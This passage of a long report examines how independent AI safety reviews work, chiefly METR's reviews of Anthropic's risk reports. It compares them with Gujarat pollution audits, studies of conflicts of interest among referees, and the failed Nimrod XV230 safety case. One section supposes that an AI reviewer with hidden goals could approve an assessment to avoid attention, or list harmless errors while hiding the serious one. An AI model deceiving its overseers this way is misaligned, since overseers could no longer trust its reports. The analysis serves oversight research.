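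Anthropic also expects evaluators to have expertise, including an understanding of how tests can mislead, and to be independent, meaning they should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for the November assessment, though it used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatability is the hardest of these to achieve under the present terms, because people without access to the data can't repeat the analysis.

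### Claude as a reviewer

Anthropic also had its own AI model, Claude, review the assessment of misalignment. "Claude's review of this risk assessment" takes up about two of the report's 186 pages, directly after the company's overall judgement of the risk. This is not external review, since Claude is Anthropic's product, but a model can read a long document in minutes, needs no confidentiality agreement and could comment on every draft before a release.

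The reviewer's approval is hard to interpret because the assessment concerns whether models like the reviewer have dangerous goals. Suppose a trustworthy model would approve a sound assessment 80% of the time, and a model with hidden goals would approve it 90% of the time to avoid attention. Approval would then slightly raise the odds of hidden goals, by a factor of 1.125. Whatever the exact numbers, a favourable verdict is weak evidence when both kinds of model have reason to give it.

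A person can check a specific objection, such as that two numbers conflict or that a claim lacks evidence, regardless of why the model raised it. However, a model with hidden goals could list several real but harmless errors and leave out the important one, which would make the review look thorough.

Anthropic could test the model's competence as a critic by planting known errors in a draft and counting how many it finds. This would be weaker evidence of the model's honesty, because it might recognise the planted errors as a test. For now, an AI reviewer seems most useful for finding mistakes before human critics read the draft, and least useful as further support for the conclusion.

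### METR's objections from May

The August report was the first edition in which Anthropic could respond to METR's criticism of the section on automated research. METR (2026) had found the employee survey weak, objected that Anthropic ignored acceleration short of full automation, and asked for evidence that would give earlier warning. The new edition addresses some of these criticisms, though the timing alone does not show that METR caused the changes.

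The clearest improvement is on partial automation. In August, Anthropic discussed how much AI was speeding up research that people still directed, and its threshold covers a doubling of progress whether or not any researcher has lost their job. Anthropic updated that threshold between the two reports. METR's objections had reached the company by late March, more than three months before the new policy took effect, so they could have contributed to the change. Anthropic's own experience of faster research explains it equally well.

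METR had asked for leading indicators. By August the private report contained at least one, which METR used to calculate the figure of 1.97, but the public learned only that the factor was less than two. The evidence improved more inside the company than in the published document, and an ordinary reader comparing the February and August editions would have missed this.

Self-reports by staff remain a weakness. METR had recommended a larger sample and more detailed answers than "unlikely". The October Slack polls produced a number rather than a yes or no, but respondents chose whether to react to a message, so they were not a random sample, and they may have seen their colleagues' votes before voting. These polls were separate from the February survey, and METR gave them little weight.

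METR's objection also changed. In May, it accepted Anthropic's risk rating but not the evidence for it. In November, it agreed that the risk was "low" but disputed how close Anthropic was to its own warning level. The second disagreement is narrower and much easier to settle because it concerns a defined threshold and a measurable rate.

### The reviews and the release of models

Both reviews came too late to affect the release of any model already in use by July 15, the end of the period that the report covers. The October review appeared 97 days after that date, and the November review 113 days after. If METR is right that the pace of progress has doubled, 113 days brought as much progress as more than seven months at the old pace. Agreement that the July models were low-risk is therefore weak evidence about the models that Anthropic's staff were using when the reviews appeared.

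On September 22, METR published a summary of its pre-deployment evaluation of a newer Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5. Unlike either review of the August report, this evaluation came early enough to inform the release of the model it covered. But a model evaluation would not normally reveal that a public sentence about research speed was more confident than the private analysis behind it.

Model 2 raises a further problem for critique before release, because Anthropic has no plans to release it and a review timed to a public launch would never take place. METR argued as early as January 2025 that AI models can be dangerous before public deployment, so it considered pre-deployment testing an inadequate basis for managing the risks. If the main danger is that a model speeds up the building of its successor, or sabotages that work, the decision that matters is whether to let staff start using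 it. Anthropic describes its review process for that decision in the August report, and outside critics would have to take part at that stage to influence the decision.

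## Pollution auditors in Gujarat and reviewers with conflicts of interest

METR needs Anthropic's permission to see anything the company has not published, and Anthropic can withdraw that permission. A reviewer in this position has a conflict of interest, meaning a personal or financial reason to prefer one conclusion to another. Nobody has measured how much such conflicts distort reviews of AI safety cases, but economists have measured their effect on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there chose their own auditors, and a second team could check the auditors' results by repeating the measurements.

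### Auditors hired by the plants they inspected

Since the 1990s, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Under the ordinary system, each plant chose an auditor from a list approved by the state's pollution board and paid the auditor an agreed fee. The auditor sampled the plant's chimney emissions and waste water and reported the results to the board, which could close a plant that broke the limits or have its electricity cut off. The plant therefore wanted a clean report, and an auditor who hoped for more work had good reason to supply one.

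Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. They took 473 plants, moved about half of them to new rules at random and left the rest under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit. Plants had usually paid less.
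- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, about a fifth of them.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures were close to the repeat measurements.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

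The board could learn almost nothing from a clean report. Of every 100 plants, 59 were over the limit, but auditors reported violations at only 7. If those 7 violations were all real, 52 of the 93 plants with clean reports (56%) were over the limit, compared with 59% of all plants. A reported violation was much more informative, because an auditor had nothing to gain by inventing one.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. If the reduction was the same for particulates, only about ten plants in 100 would have been falsely reported as compliant, and about 20% of the plants reported as compliant would have been over the limit. Plants under the new rules also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to plants under the old rules, mostly because the heaviest polluters cut back.

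None of the AI reviews provides evidence this good. Duflo and colleagues checked the auditors' conclusions against physical measurements and then observed whether the plants changed their behavior. They measured both how accurate the conclusions were and how they affected decisions, the two kinds of improvement hardest to observe in a safety case.

### Which of the changes mattered

Random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the repeat checks all began together, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. Perhaps the repeat checks had the largest effect, because auditors feared getting caught. Or perhaps auditors became honest once a plant could no longer drop them.

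The bonus for accuracy was the only change that started later, in the second year. Comparing audits under the new rules before and after it began can't isolate its effect, because by then the auditors had also had a year to learn that the repeat checks were real.

The experiment helps separate the auditors' incentives from their characters, because some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones. Dishonest individuals therefore can't be the whole explanation for false reports. Critics often ask whether a particular reviewer of an AI developer is trustworthy, but replacing that reviewer may do little good if the new one faces the same incentives.

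These audits differ from the review of a safety case in two important ways. First, an auditor's reading can be checked by measuring the emissions again, but there is no such check on a judgement that a model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Second, the audits went to a pollution board that could punish plants. If the board had ignored the audits, honest reports might not have reduced pollution at all.

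A second reviewer could still check some parts of a safety case in the same way, by rerunning a test, rereading the raw answers to a survey or asking a different employee the same question. Suppose a risk report contains 100 factual statements and three are wrong. A reviewer who checks 20 of them at random has a 49% chance of finding at least one error. Random checks would be a poor way to find every mistake, but a developer that cannot predict which 20 the reviewer will pick has a reason to check all 100.

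### Referees who know the authors

The auditors in Gujarat had an obvious financial conflict of interest. Conflicts from friendship or a shared career are harder to assess, because a reviewer who knows the author may also understand the work better.

In *Clubs and Networks in Economics Reviewing* (2022), Scott Carrell, David Figlio and Lester Lusher studied such ties at the *Journal of Human Resources*. An editor there can reject a paper at once or send it to referees, who recommend whether to publish it. Editors were more likely to send a paper to referees if its author had attended the same PhD programme as the editor, had worked in the same department or was close to the editor in the network of coauthors. Referees also gave better evaluations to authors from their own PhD programme and to former colleagues. Editors don't assign papers at random, so Carrell and colleagues used several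 kinds of fixed effects.

This pattern could arise because editors lower the bar for friends, or because they recognise good papers by authors they know that a stranger would miss. The later success of the published papers can help to distinguish these explanations. Papers by connected authors should do worse after publication than other papers if editors lower the bar, and at least as well if editors are better informed.

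Carrell and colleagues found some evidence that papers with closer ties between author and editor received fewer citations, which points to favouritism. Jonathan Brogaard, Joseph Engelberg and Christopher Parsons (2014) found the opposite in *Networks and Productivity*, which covers 30 economics and finance journals. While an economist edited a journal, colleagues at the same university published about twice as many papers in it as at other times, and those papers were cited significantly more than others. Citations are an imperfect test because well-connected authors may have more friends to cite them, but the result held when Brogaard and colleagues excluded self-citations and citations from the same journal.

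*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Danielle Li, 2017) studied the committees that assess grant applications at the US National Institutes of Health. Evaluators were better at judging the quality of projects in their own area, but were also biased in favour of them. The benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, so excluding everyone with a conflict of interest could have made the decisions worse.

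A made-up example shows how this could apply to AI. A reviewer with friends at a developer understands its methods and finds 70% of the serious faults in a safety case, but plays down a fifth of those and so reports 56%. A stranger reports every fault they find but finds only 40%. The first reviewer's report is more useful despite its bias. The best arrangement would keep that reviewer's knowledge while making it harder to leave faults out.

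### Choosing, paying and dismissing AI reviewers

| | Ordinary audits in Gujarat | Reformed audits in Gujarat | METR's reviews of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | The plant | A random draw | Mainly Anthropic |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | METR's donors |
| What the reviewer gets from the company | A fee | Nothing | Access and free use of its models |
| Who can dismiss the reviewer | The plant | Not the plant | Anthropic |
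| Independent repeat checks | Rare | A random sample | None announced |

METR differs most from the old Gujarat auditors in how it is financed. It relies on donations and has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction. It does accept "significant free tokens" from developers (free use of their models) and uses them for evaluations, research and engineering.

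Anthropic's other arrangement is closer to the ordinary Gujarat system. In September 2026 the company engaged the consultancy Accenture to test its models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, an average of at least $200 million a year. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR asked donors for about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026.

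*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its work, and that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. The criteria Anthropic published the following month rule out financial or operational dependence on the company. Accenture is large enough to survive the loss of one client, but the managers who run its evaluation business might still be reluctant to lose Anthropic. Accenture also earns money by helping other companies adopt AI, which gives it another reason to want good relations with a leading developer.

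Paying evaluators is not necessarily wrong. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair compensation. Gujarat's plants often paid too little for a proper audit, and an AI evaluator without funding can't test a model properly either. The problem in Gujarat was that each plant chose its own auditor, set the fee and could hire a different auditor the following year.

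Operational dependence is almost impossible to avoid. Any evaluator working inside Anthropic needs the company's equipment, accounts and cooperation, and will need them again for the next review. METR disclosed in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced how it ran the process and how hard it resisted redactions. It also disclosed that it had left out some unflattering claims.

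This disclosure is the best direct evidence that dependence on access changes what an AI reviewer publishes. It concerns a different project from METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, but METR had the same need for access in those reviews. The effect was also subtler than in Gujarat, where auditors reported false numbers. Readers can sometimes detect a false number by checking it, but they can't tell when a claim has been left out.

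### The argument over METR's independence

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators such as METR "employee-like access". He compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), a response by the blogger SE Gyges, concludes that METR is not a meaningful check.

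Gyges's most serious objection concerns METR's social ties. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shared a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would normally have to withdraw from an audit. The research on referees and grant committees suggests that these ties may help METR as well as bias it, but it gives no reason to ignore the ties.

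The essay also traces METR's money. By Gyges's account:

- The main funders of Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic organisation, are investors in Anthropic.
- Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei.
- Coefficient funded the Alignment Research Center, the organisation from which METR separated.
- METR later received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that Coefficient had funded.

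Gyges suspects that Coefficient meant the RAND money for METR but admits that this can't be proved. METR's rule against donations from employees leaves a real gap because it would not exclude investors. However, this conflict is weaker than the one in Gujarat, where a plant paid its auditor for a particular report and could punish the auditor for an unwelcome one. A donor to an organisation that studies AI risk may well want it to find problems, even if the donor also owns shares in a developer.

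Another objection is that outside reviewers have too few staff to check everything. METR reportedly had about 35 employees, while Anthropic employs thousands. But the repeat checks in Gujarat also covered only a random sample, and a team of six could have a similar effect if it could choose freely what to examine. The terms of METR's assessment of Anthropic that autumn let the company refuse individual requests, which made this kind of checking less effective.

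The lack of legal authority may be the most important objection, though Gyges considers it the least important. Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot expel supervisors whose findings it dislikes. Ending access would attract attention, especially now that, as Boero reported, Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions. But a company could decline to renew an agreement, or give the next project to a friendlier evaluator, without any public dispute.

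The essay accuses Amodei of deliberately misleading the public with the banking comparison, and METR of going along with it. The evidence shows that the comparison is poor, but not that anyone meant to deceive. METR had also been modest about its role in the past. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* reproduces METR's statement that it had not intended to claim "to have audited anything", or to provide meaningful oversight, and that its early work with GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots.

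*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also reports doubts about the field's science and independence. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes attacks on some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long worried about AI. That objection differs from Gyges's because a reviewer committed to the movement might exaggerate the danger.

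METR's later work provides some evidence on the dispute. In November it said that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, though the company had publicly suggested otherwise. The reasoning about the Gujarat audits implies that a finding from a reviewer with ties to the company is more credible when it is unwelcome to the company. The statement also shows that METR was willing to contradict Anthropic publicly on an important point.

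But METR has also agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating in at least four reviews, and conflicts of interest make these favourable verdicts harder to interpret than critical ones. METR may have agreed because the risk was low. Reviewers without such ties would need to rate the risk independently from the same evidence to show how much METR's ties matter.

### Gaps in the rules on disclosure

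The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has written a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. Its contributors include METR staff, whose own independence the standard would be used to certify.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) compares AEF-1 with the conflict-of-interest rules of medical and scientific journals. The question in AEF-1 is whether anyone working on an evaluation is *simultaneously* employed by the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the company last month or expects to join it next month can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

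Bak-Coleman's clearest example comes from METR's November assessment of Anthropic. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, which METR disclosed alongside the assessment. The answer to the AEF-1 question was still "No", which was correct because the question covered only current employment. The question is too narrow, since a possible future salary at Anthropic could influence an evaluator as much as a present one.

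The standard also bars control by the developer under review but does not expressly bar control by a competitor. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, an AI research company, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. A competitor's investment could make a review too harsh, which would give the developer good grounds for dismissing its findings.

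Bak-Coleman describes how two American heart associations let experts with a relevant commercial tie discuss a medical guideline, but not vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. This is more sensible than a simple ban. AI reviews could similarly draw on people who know a developer well without relying on their approval. Those people would look for faults and explain what they found, and people without ties to the developer would decide whether the evidence supported its conclusion.

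Disclosure alone is a modest remedy, because it lets readers discount a favourable review but they can't know from it by how much. Gujarat's board presumably knew that plants were paying their auditors, and the false reports continued until the researchers changed the rules.

### Publishing the evidence

Another way to deal with a biased reviewer is to make the review easy to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works for METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Outsiders would still have to trust that evaluators were not lying, but could judge for themselves what the evidence meant.

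Cotra expects three benefits:

- **Companies could learn from each other.** Legal and social barriers make it hard for competitors to share safety methods privately, so they rely on published reports, which rarely give enough detail for others to copy a method and see whether it works.
- **Scientists outside the companies could take part.** They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but gain much less than the companies' employees from faster development. Cotra thinks they would strike a different balance between safety and speed.
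- **Outsiders could evaluate the evaluators.** If an evaluator published only a verdict, nobody could tell whether the investigation had been any good. With the evidence and methods in public, it would be harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

The last benefit is a partial answer to Gyges. If outsiders can follow every step from the evidence to the conclusion, it matters much less whether the writer has friends at Anthropic. In METR's November review, for example, readers could do the arithmetic for the comparison of public and private figures themselves.

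However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found informative in that project, so the public never saw it. Cotra had acknowledged that redactions would make perfect transparency impossible. Her argument therefore works best for evidence that a company has no reason to hide, and readers still depend on the evaluator's judgement where the company keeps the most secret. Readers of a published review also cannot see what the evaluator decided not to investigate, or which unflattering claims it chose to omit.

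Cotra has another objection to treating evaluators as auditors. Auditors check claims against standards, and she thinks neither are ready. Companies' statements about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and no company makes public claims that cover all the important questions. She would prefer outsiders to develop their own hypotheses about the risks and look for evidence, as scientists do.

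Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) instead proposes that evaluators start with developers' safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. This would give companies a reason to make their claims precise, because an evaluator could publicly report that a vague claim was impossible to check. Cotra's approach is better at finding dangers that the developer never mentioned. An evaluator could do both, but time spent checking the company's argument leaves less time to look for dangers outside it. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case did some of both.

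### Taking selection and payment away from the developer

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, includes several rules meant to protect auditors' independence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. People moving between a developer and an auditor would have to wait out a cooling-off period. This last rule would address the case of the evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic better than the AEF-1 question does, though an evaluator could still hope to be hired once the period ended.

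The proposal also includes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American companies. This body would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It is the proposal's closest equivalent to Gujarat's repeat checks. It would be most useful if it redid parts of randomly chosen audits instead of only reading the auditors' paperwork.

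Brundage and colleagues want companies to share unredacted reports with their boards and, in some cases, with regulators, even if the public gets a shorter version. Someone with authority over the developer could then read the whole argument, which would help with the problem of secret evidence. The paper's many authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, who have relevant experience but also an interest in a larger market for outside audits.

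Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternative ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help to set up. An evaluator would then depend less on any single developer.

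A common fund resembles the central payment in Gujarat, but the experiment does not show that central payment works by itself. If each developer still picked its own evaluator, lenient evaluators would get more work from the fund than strict ones. Developers would also share an interest in lenient reviews if they jointly controlled the fund. Someone other than the developers would have to choose the evaluators, at random from a qualified list or by another method that developers could not influence. With only a handful of qualified organisations, a random draw would often pick one with ties to the developer or little experience of the subject, so the list would have to grow first.

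Anthropic has already given its Long-Term Benefit Trust some control over the selection of reviewers. This is a useful check on the company's executives, but the Trust is part of Anthropic's own governance, and it approves a choice the company has made.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, the first American state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. A developer that disliked its auditor's findings could no longer refuse to be audited, which answers part of Gyges's complaint about voluntary access.

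Requiring audits by law does not make them honest, though. Gujarat also required its plants to have an annual audit by an approved outsider, and the auditors still missed or concealed most of the violations. How honest the audits in Illinois are will depend largely on who chooses the auditors, who pays them and whether anyone repeats their work. Gujarat's pollution board acted on the experiment in 2015, when it began to assign auditors at random across the state.

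## The Nimrod aircraft safety case and its independent adviser

The outcome is known for the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF), whereas nobody yet knows whether the AI safety cases reached the right conclusions about catastrophic risk. The Ministry of Defence completed a safety case for the Nimrod in 2005, with an outside company as independent adviser. On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230 took on fuel from a tanker aircraft over Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds the crew received a fire warning, and about six minutes later the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

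The defence secretary asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the wider causes of the loss, and the investigation took two years. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss. His executive summary, available in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, criticises all three organisations that took part in the safety case.

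The fire started where a very hot air duct ran through a compartment that fuel could reach. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling. Engineers had created this danger in three steps, by installing the duct in about 1969, adding an air-conditioning system that used it in about 1979 and fitting permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. In its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator that Britain set up after the inquiry, considers it at least as likely as not that no part of the aircraft failed. Looking for broken parts could not have revealed such a danger. Finding it required analysing how the duct and the refuelling equipment could interact, as a safety case should.

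### Unfinished work at the handover

BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the safety case. The ministry's Nimrod team completed the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

BAE left 40% of the hazards "open", with work still to do, and 30% "unclassified", without a risk category. The fire hazard from the duct, H73, was in both groups, so the share of unfinished hazards was at least 40% but below 70%.

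At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the ministry and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the job. Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. That doesn't excuse the ministry or QinetiQ, because anyone who read BAE's reports could have seen the gaps. A reader who checked five hazards at random would have had a 92% chance of finding at least one open (1 − 0.6^5).

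The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully either. It then rated the outstanding risks itself and classified H73 as "tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader, Air Commodore George Baber, told the inquest that the assessment contained mistakes and had graded an explosion in the compartment as "improbable".

### False statements about the fire hazard

The safety case contained several false statements that made a fire seem unlikely or easy to control. The first two columns below follow the Military Aviation Authority's account, and the third suggests how a reviewer could have found each error.

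| Statement in the safety case | Actual situation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| A system in the compartment would detect and put out a fire | The compartment had no such system | Look at the aircraft |
| The hot duct was in use only during engine start | It was routinely in use throughout flights | Ask the crew |
| Insulation covered the duct and kept its surface cooler | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places | Look at the aircraft |
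| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight | Check the maintenance records |

BAE's leak rate was far too low. If the fleet flew 10,000 hours a year (an illustrative figure), one leak in a million hours would mean one leak per century, whereas a leak a fortnight is 26 a year. BAE may have meant the rate to apply to each coupling, but with 300 couplings per aircraft (also illustrative), it would still predict only three leaks a year.

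The statement about fire protection was especially harmful because it made the other errors seem less important. A reader who wondered what would happen if fuel reached the duct could have concluded that the aircraft would put the fire out. The Military Aviation Authority points out that a false safeguard like this can discourage people from examining a hazard further.

The safety case also omitted a hazard. A valve just in front of the compartment could release fuel during refuelling, and RAF experience had shown that this fuel could run along the outside of the aircraft and re-enter further along. A reviewer could have checked every statement in the safety case without noticing the omission. Another warning came in November 2004, when the duct ruptured on a different Nimrod while the safety case was still being prepared. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture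 and priorities*, nobody considered what this meant for the rest of the fleet or for the safety case.

A reviewer who read the reports would therefore have found the unfinished work but not all of the errors. Finding the rest required help from the people who flew and repaired the aircraft. Crews at the Nimrod's base, RAF Kinloss, did not know the original safety case existed, and the only computer terminal with full access to it was at a BAE site.

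### What QinetiQ read, asked and signed

QinetiQ signed off BAE's work without having read any of BAE's reports, contrary to the relevant regulations and standards. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ also:

- never clarified what its role was
- sent someone to the critical handover meeting without an adequate briefing
- failed to ask any intelligent questions at the key meetings
- did not check whether BAE had rated the risks appropriately or included evidence for its safeguards

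The ministry was partly to blame for the confusion about QinetiQ's role, because it never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case. QinetiQ was called the independent adviser, but nobody had decided what it was supposed to check.

The number of organisations involved may have made matters worse. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to the oil and gas industry, describes a belief that the ministry could relax once it had given the safety case to the manufacturer, BAE. BAE could expect the ministry and its adviser, QinetiQ, to catch any mistakes. QinetiQ's signature then made it look as if any mistakes had been caught.

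A record of what the reviewer read, what they asked and how the company answered is therefore much better evidence that a review took place than the mere presence of a reviewer. METR's reviews of Anthropic provide such a record, but even a good record doesn't show that the reviewer found the most important faults.

### Why nobody challenged the safety case

Haddon-Cave's main explanation is that everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They saw the safety case as a way to document what they already knew. Hawkins connects this failure to confirmation bias and quotes Haddon-Cave's view that safety cases should be about "managing risk, not assuming safety".

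Thirty years of flying is evidence of safety, but it is much weaker than it sounds. If a fleet has gone 30 years without a certain kind of fire, we can rule out only an annual chance above about 10%, at the 95% confidence level (0.905 to the power of 30 is about 0.05). The record was also less relevant than it seemed, because the permanent refuelling equipment was only about half as old as the aircraft, the RAF had started to use its Nimrods more heavily in the late 1990s, and they were getting older and harder to maintain. The RAF had also already lost Nimrods to bird strikes, electrical and mechanical failures, and a stall.

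Pressure to save time and money also contributed. BAE rushed the work and cut corners. The ministry's Nimrod team put a relatively junior person in charge of the project without enough supervision. The part of the ministry responsible for maintaining aircraft was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years, which took attention away from safety. A former senior RAF officer told Haddon-Cave that by 2004 officers who wanted promotion had to be "on top of" their budgets, whereas previously airworthiness was what counted.

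Commercial relations are harder to assess as a cause. Haddon-Cave found flaws in the relationships between the ministry, BAE and QinetiQ and recommended changes to them. The ministry was also privatising QinetiQ at the time. It sold 37.5% of the company in February 2003 and floated it on the stock market three years later, according to the National Audit Office's *The privatisation of QinetiQ* (2007). The ministry therefore still owned most of QinetiQ, its independent adviser, at the handover meetings in 2004.

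The Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-Fourth Report*, from its inquiry into QinetiQ's privatisation, warned that the arrangements protecting the independence of the company's advice needed active monitoring. This warning was general and doesn't show that ownership affected the Nimrod work. The ministry's own crews flew the aircraft, so it had strong reason to want an accurate report, unlike the polluting plants in Gujarat, which wanted clean reports from the auditors they paid. The assumption that the Nimrod was safe explains the ministry's behaviour better than a financial motive does.

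The review was also treated as a formality because people at the ministry were rewarded for agreeing rather than for asking awkward questions. Haddon-Cave thought that consensus at safety meetings gave people false comfort, and he wanted a "Mr Awkward" at the back of the room. He also objected that audits of safety cases tended to examine the process instead of the substance. A former railway inspector had similarly complained to an earlier inquiry that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. The annual audit in Anthropic's policy also examines process rather than substance.

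Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to write its own safety cases instead of paying contractors to do it, to keep them short and to rename them "risk cases". He also wanted a regulator independent of the people who operated the aircraft, so his recommendations went beyond adding outside reviewers. In a December 2009 statement (Haddon-Cave 2009, *Nimrod Review*), he welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

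### Replies from BAE and QinetiQ

BAE first responded that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. This is partly true, because most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could examine it, and the RAF's inquiry had considered a leaking coupling as likely a source of the fuel as an overflow. But the RAF and Haddon-Cave agreed that the duct had ignited the fuel, and the safety case contained false statements regardless of where the fuel came from.

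The day after the Review came out, BAE Systems went much further in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), accepting "full responsibility" for failings in how it had applied its internal procedures and apologising for them unreservedly. It did not address the finding that it had deliberately withheld the number of unfinished hazards.

Two weeks later, BAE's chairman, Dick Olver, sounded less apologetic. Asked about the Nimrod at a public lecture, he said that the Review had interviewed only 19 BAE officials and that he would not be blown off course by comments about 19 people. This account comes from *BAE Chairman dismisses Nimrod Review conclusions* (2009) by Campaign Against Arms Trade, which had been protesting outside the lecture. The number of interviews does little to rebut the Review's findings, which rest largely on the safety case itself.

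QinetiQ at first asked for time to read the Review. According to the company's announcement, *Sir Robert Nelson to head independent review for QinetiQ*, it then appointed Sir Robert Nelson, a retired High Court judge, to oversee an investigation and suspended the two employees whom Haddon-Cave had named, on full pay. In April 2010, GovConWire (2010) reported that QinetiQ had accepted Nelson's principal findings and would appoint a group-wide safety director. The company's chairman added that Nelson had found substantial improvements since 2004.

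### Research on whether reviewers find faults

The Nimrod safety case is a single example, and investigators studied it closely only because an aircraft exploded. Other advisers may have signed unread documents without an accident following, and careful reviewers may have prevented accidents unnoticed. An inquiry into one disaster can't show how often either happens.

There is little other evidence on how well reviewers find faults. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has reviewed many real safety cases as a regulator. The Military Aviation Authority reports that the Executive found poor ones with assertions in place of reasoning, unjustified assumptions and major hazards that nobody had identified. Competent reviewers can evidently find serious faults, but this list doesn't show how many safety cases had each fault or how many faults the reviewers missed.

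The safety engineer Nancy Leveson studied safety cases in depth after working as an expert consultant to the US inquiry into the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. In a mailing-list message titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson (2014) wrote that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect, and she blamed confirmation bias. If she is right, the people who approve these documents are missing many faults. However, this is an expert's impression, and she gives no count that others could check.

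*Normalisation of deviance*, in the London Review of Books, compares the Nimrod with the case of a butcher whose hazard plan contained physically impossible claims about how fast meat would cool. The plan also left out the handling of bought-in products, which later caused an outbreak of food poisoning. Inspectors had missed both faults.

Experiments would be better evidence than anecdotes. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes an experiment on whether the notation used to write a safety case affects the structure of its argument. The experiment didn't measure whether a reviewer would notice a bad argument. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, warned in 2008 that complex, colourful diagrams can make readers overconfident, so notation could matter to reviewers too. He also thought that organisations recognised the skills needed to write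 a safety case but often overlooked those needed to criticise one.

Habli and colleagues point out that most other safety activities also lack good evidence of effectiveness. Without such evidence, AI developers can't use a detection rate from older industries. To measure one, researchers could give safety engineers a document with known faults, such as the four false statements about the Nimrod's fire hazard, and count how many they find. Some engineers would work from the document alone, while others could also question the crew and inspect the aircraft.
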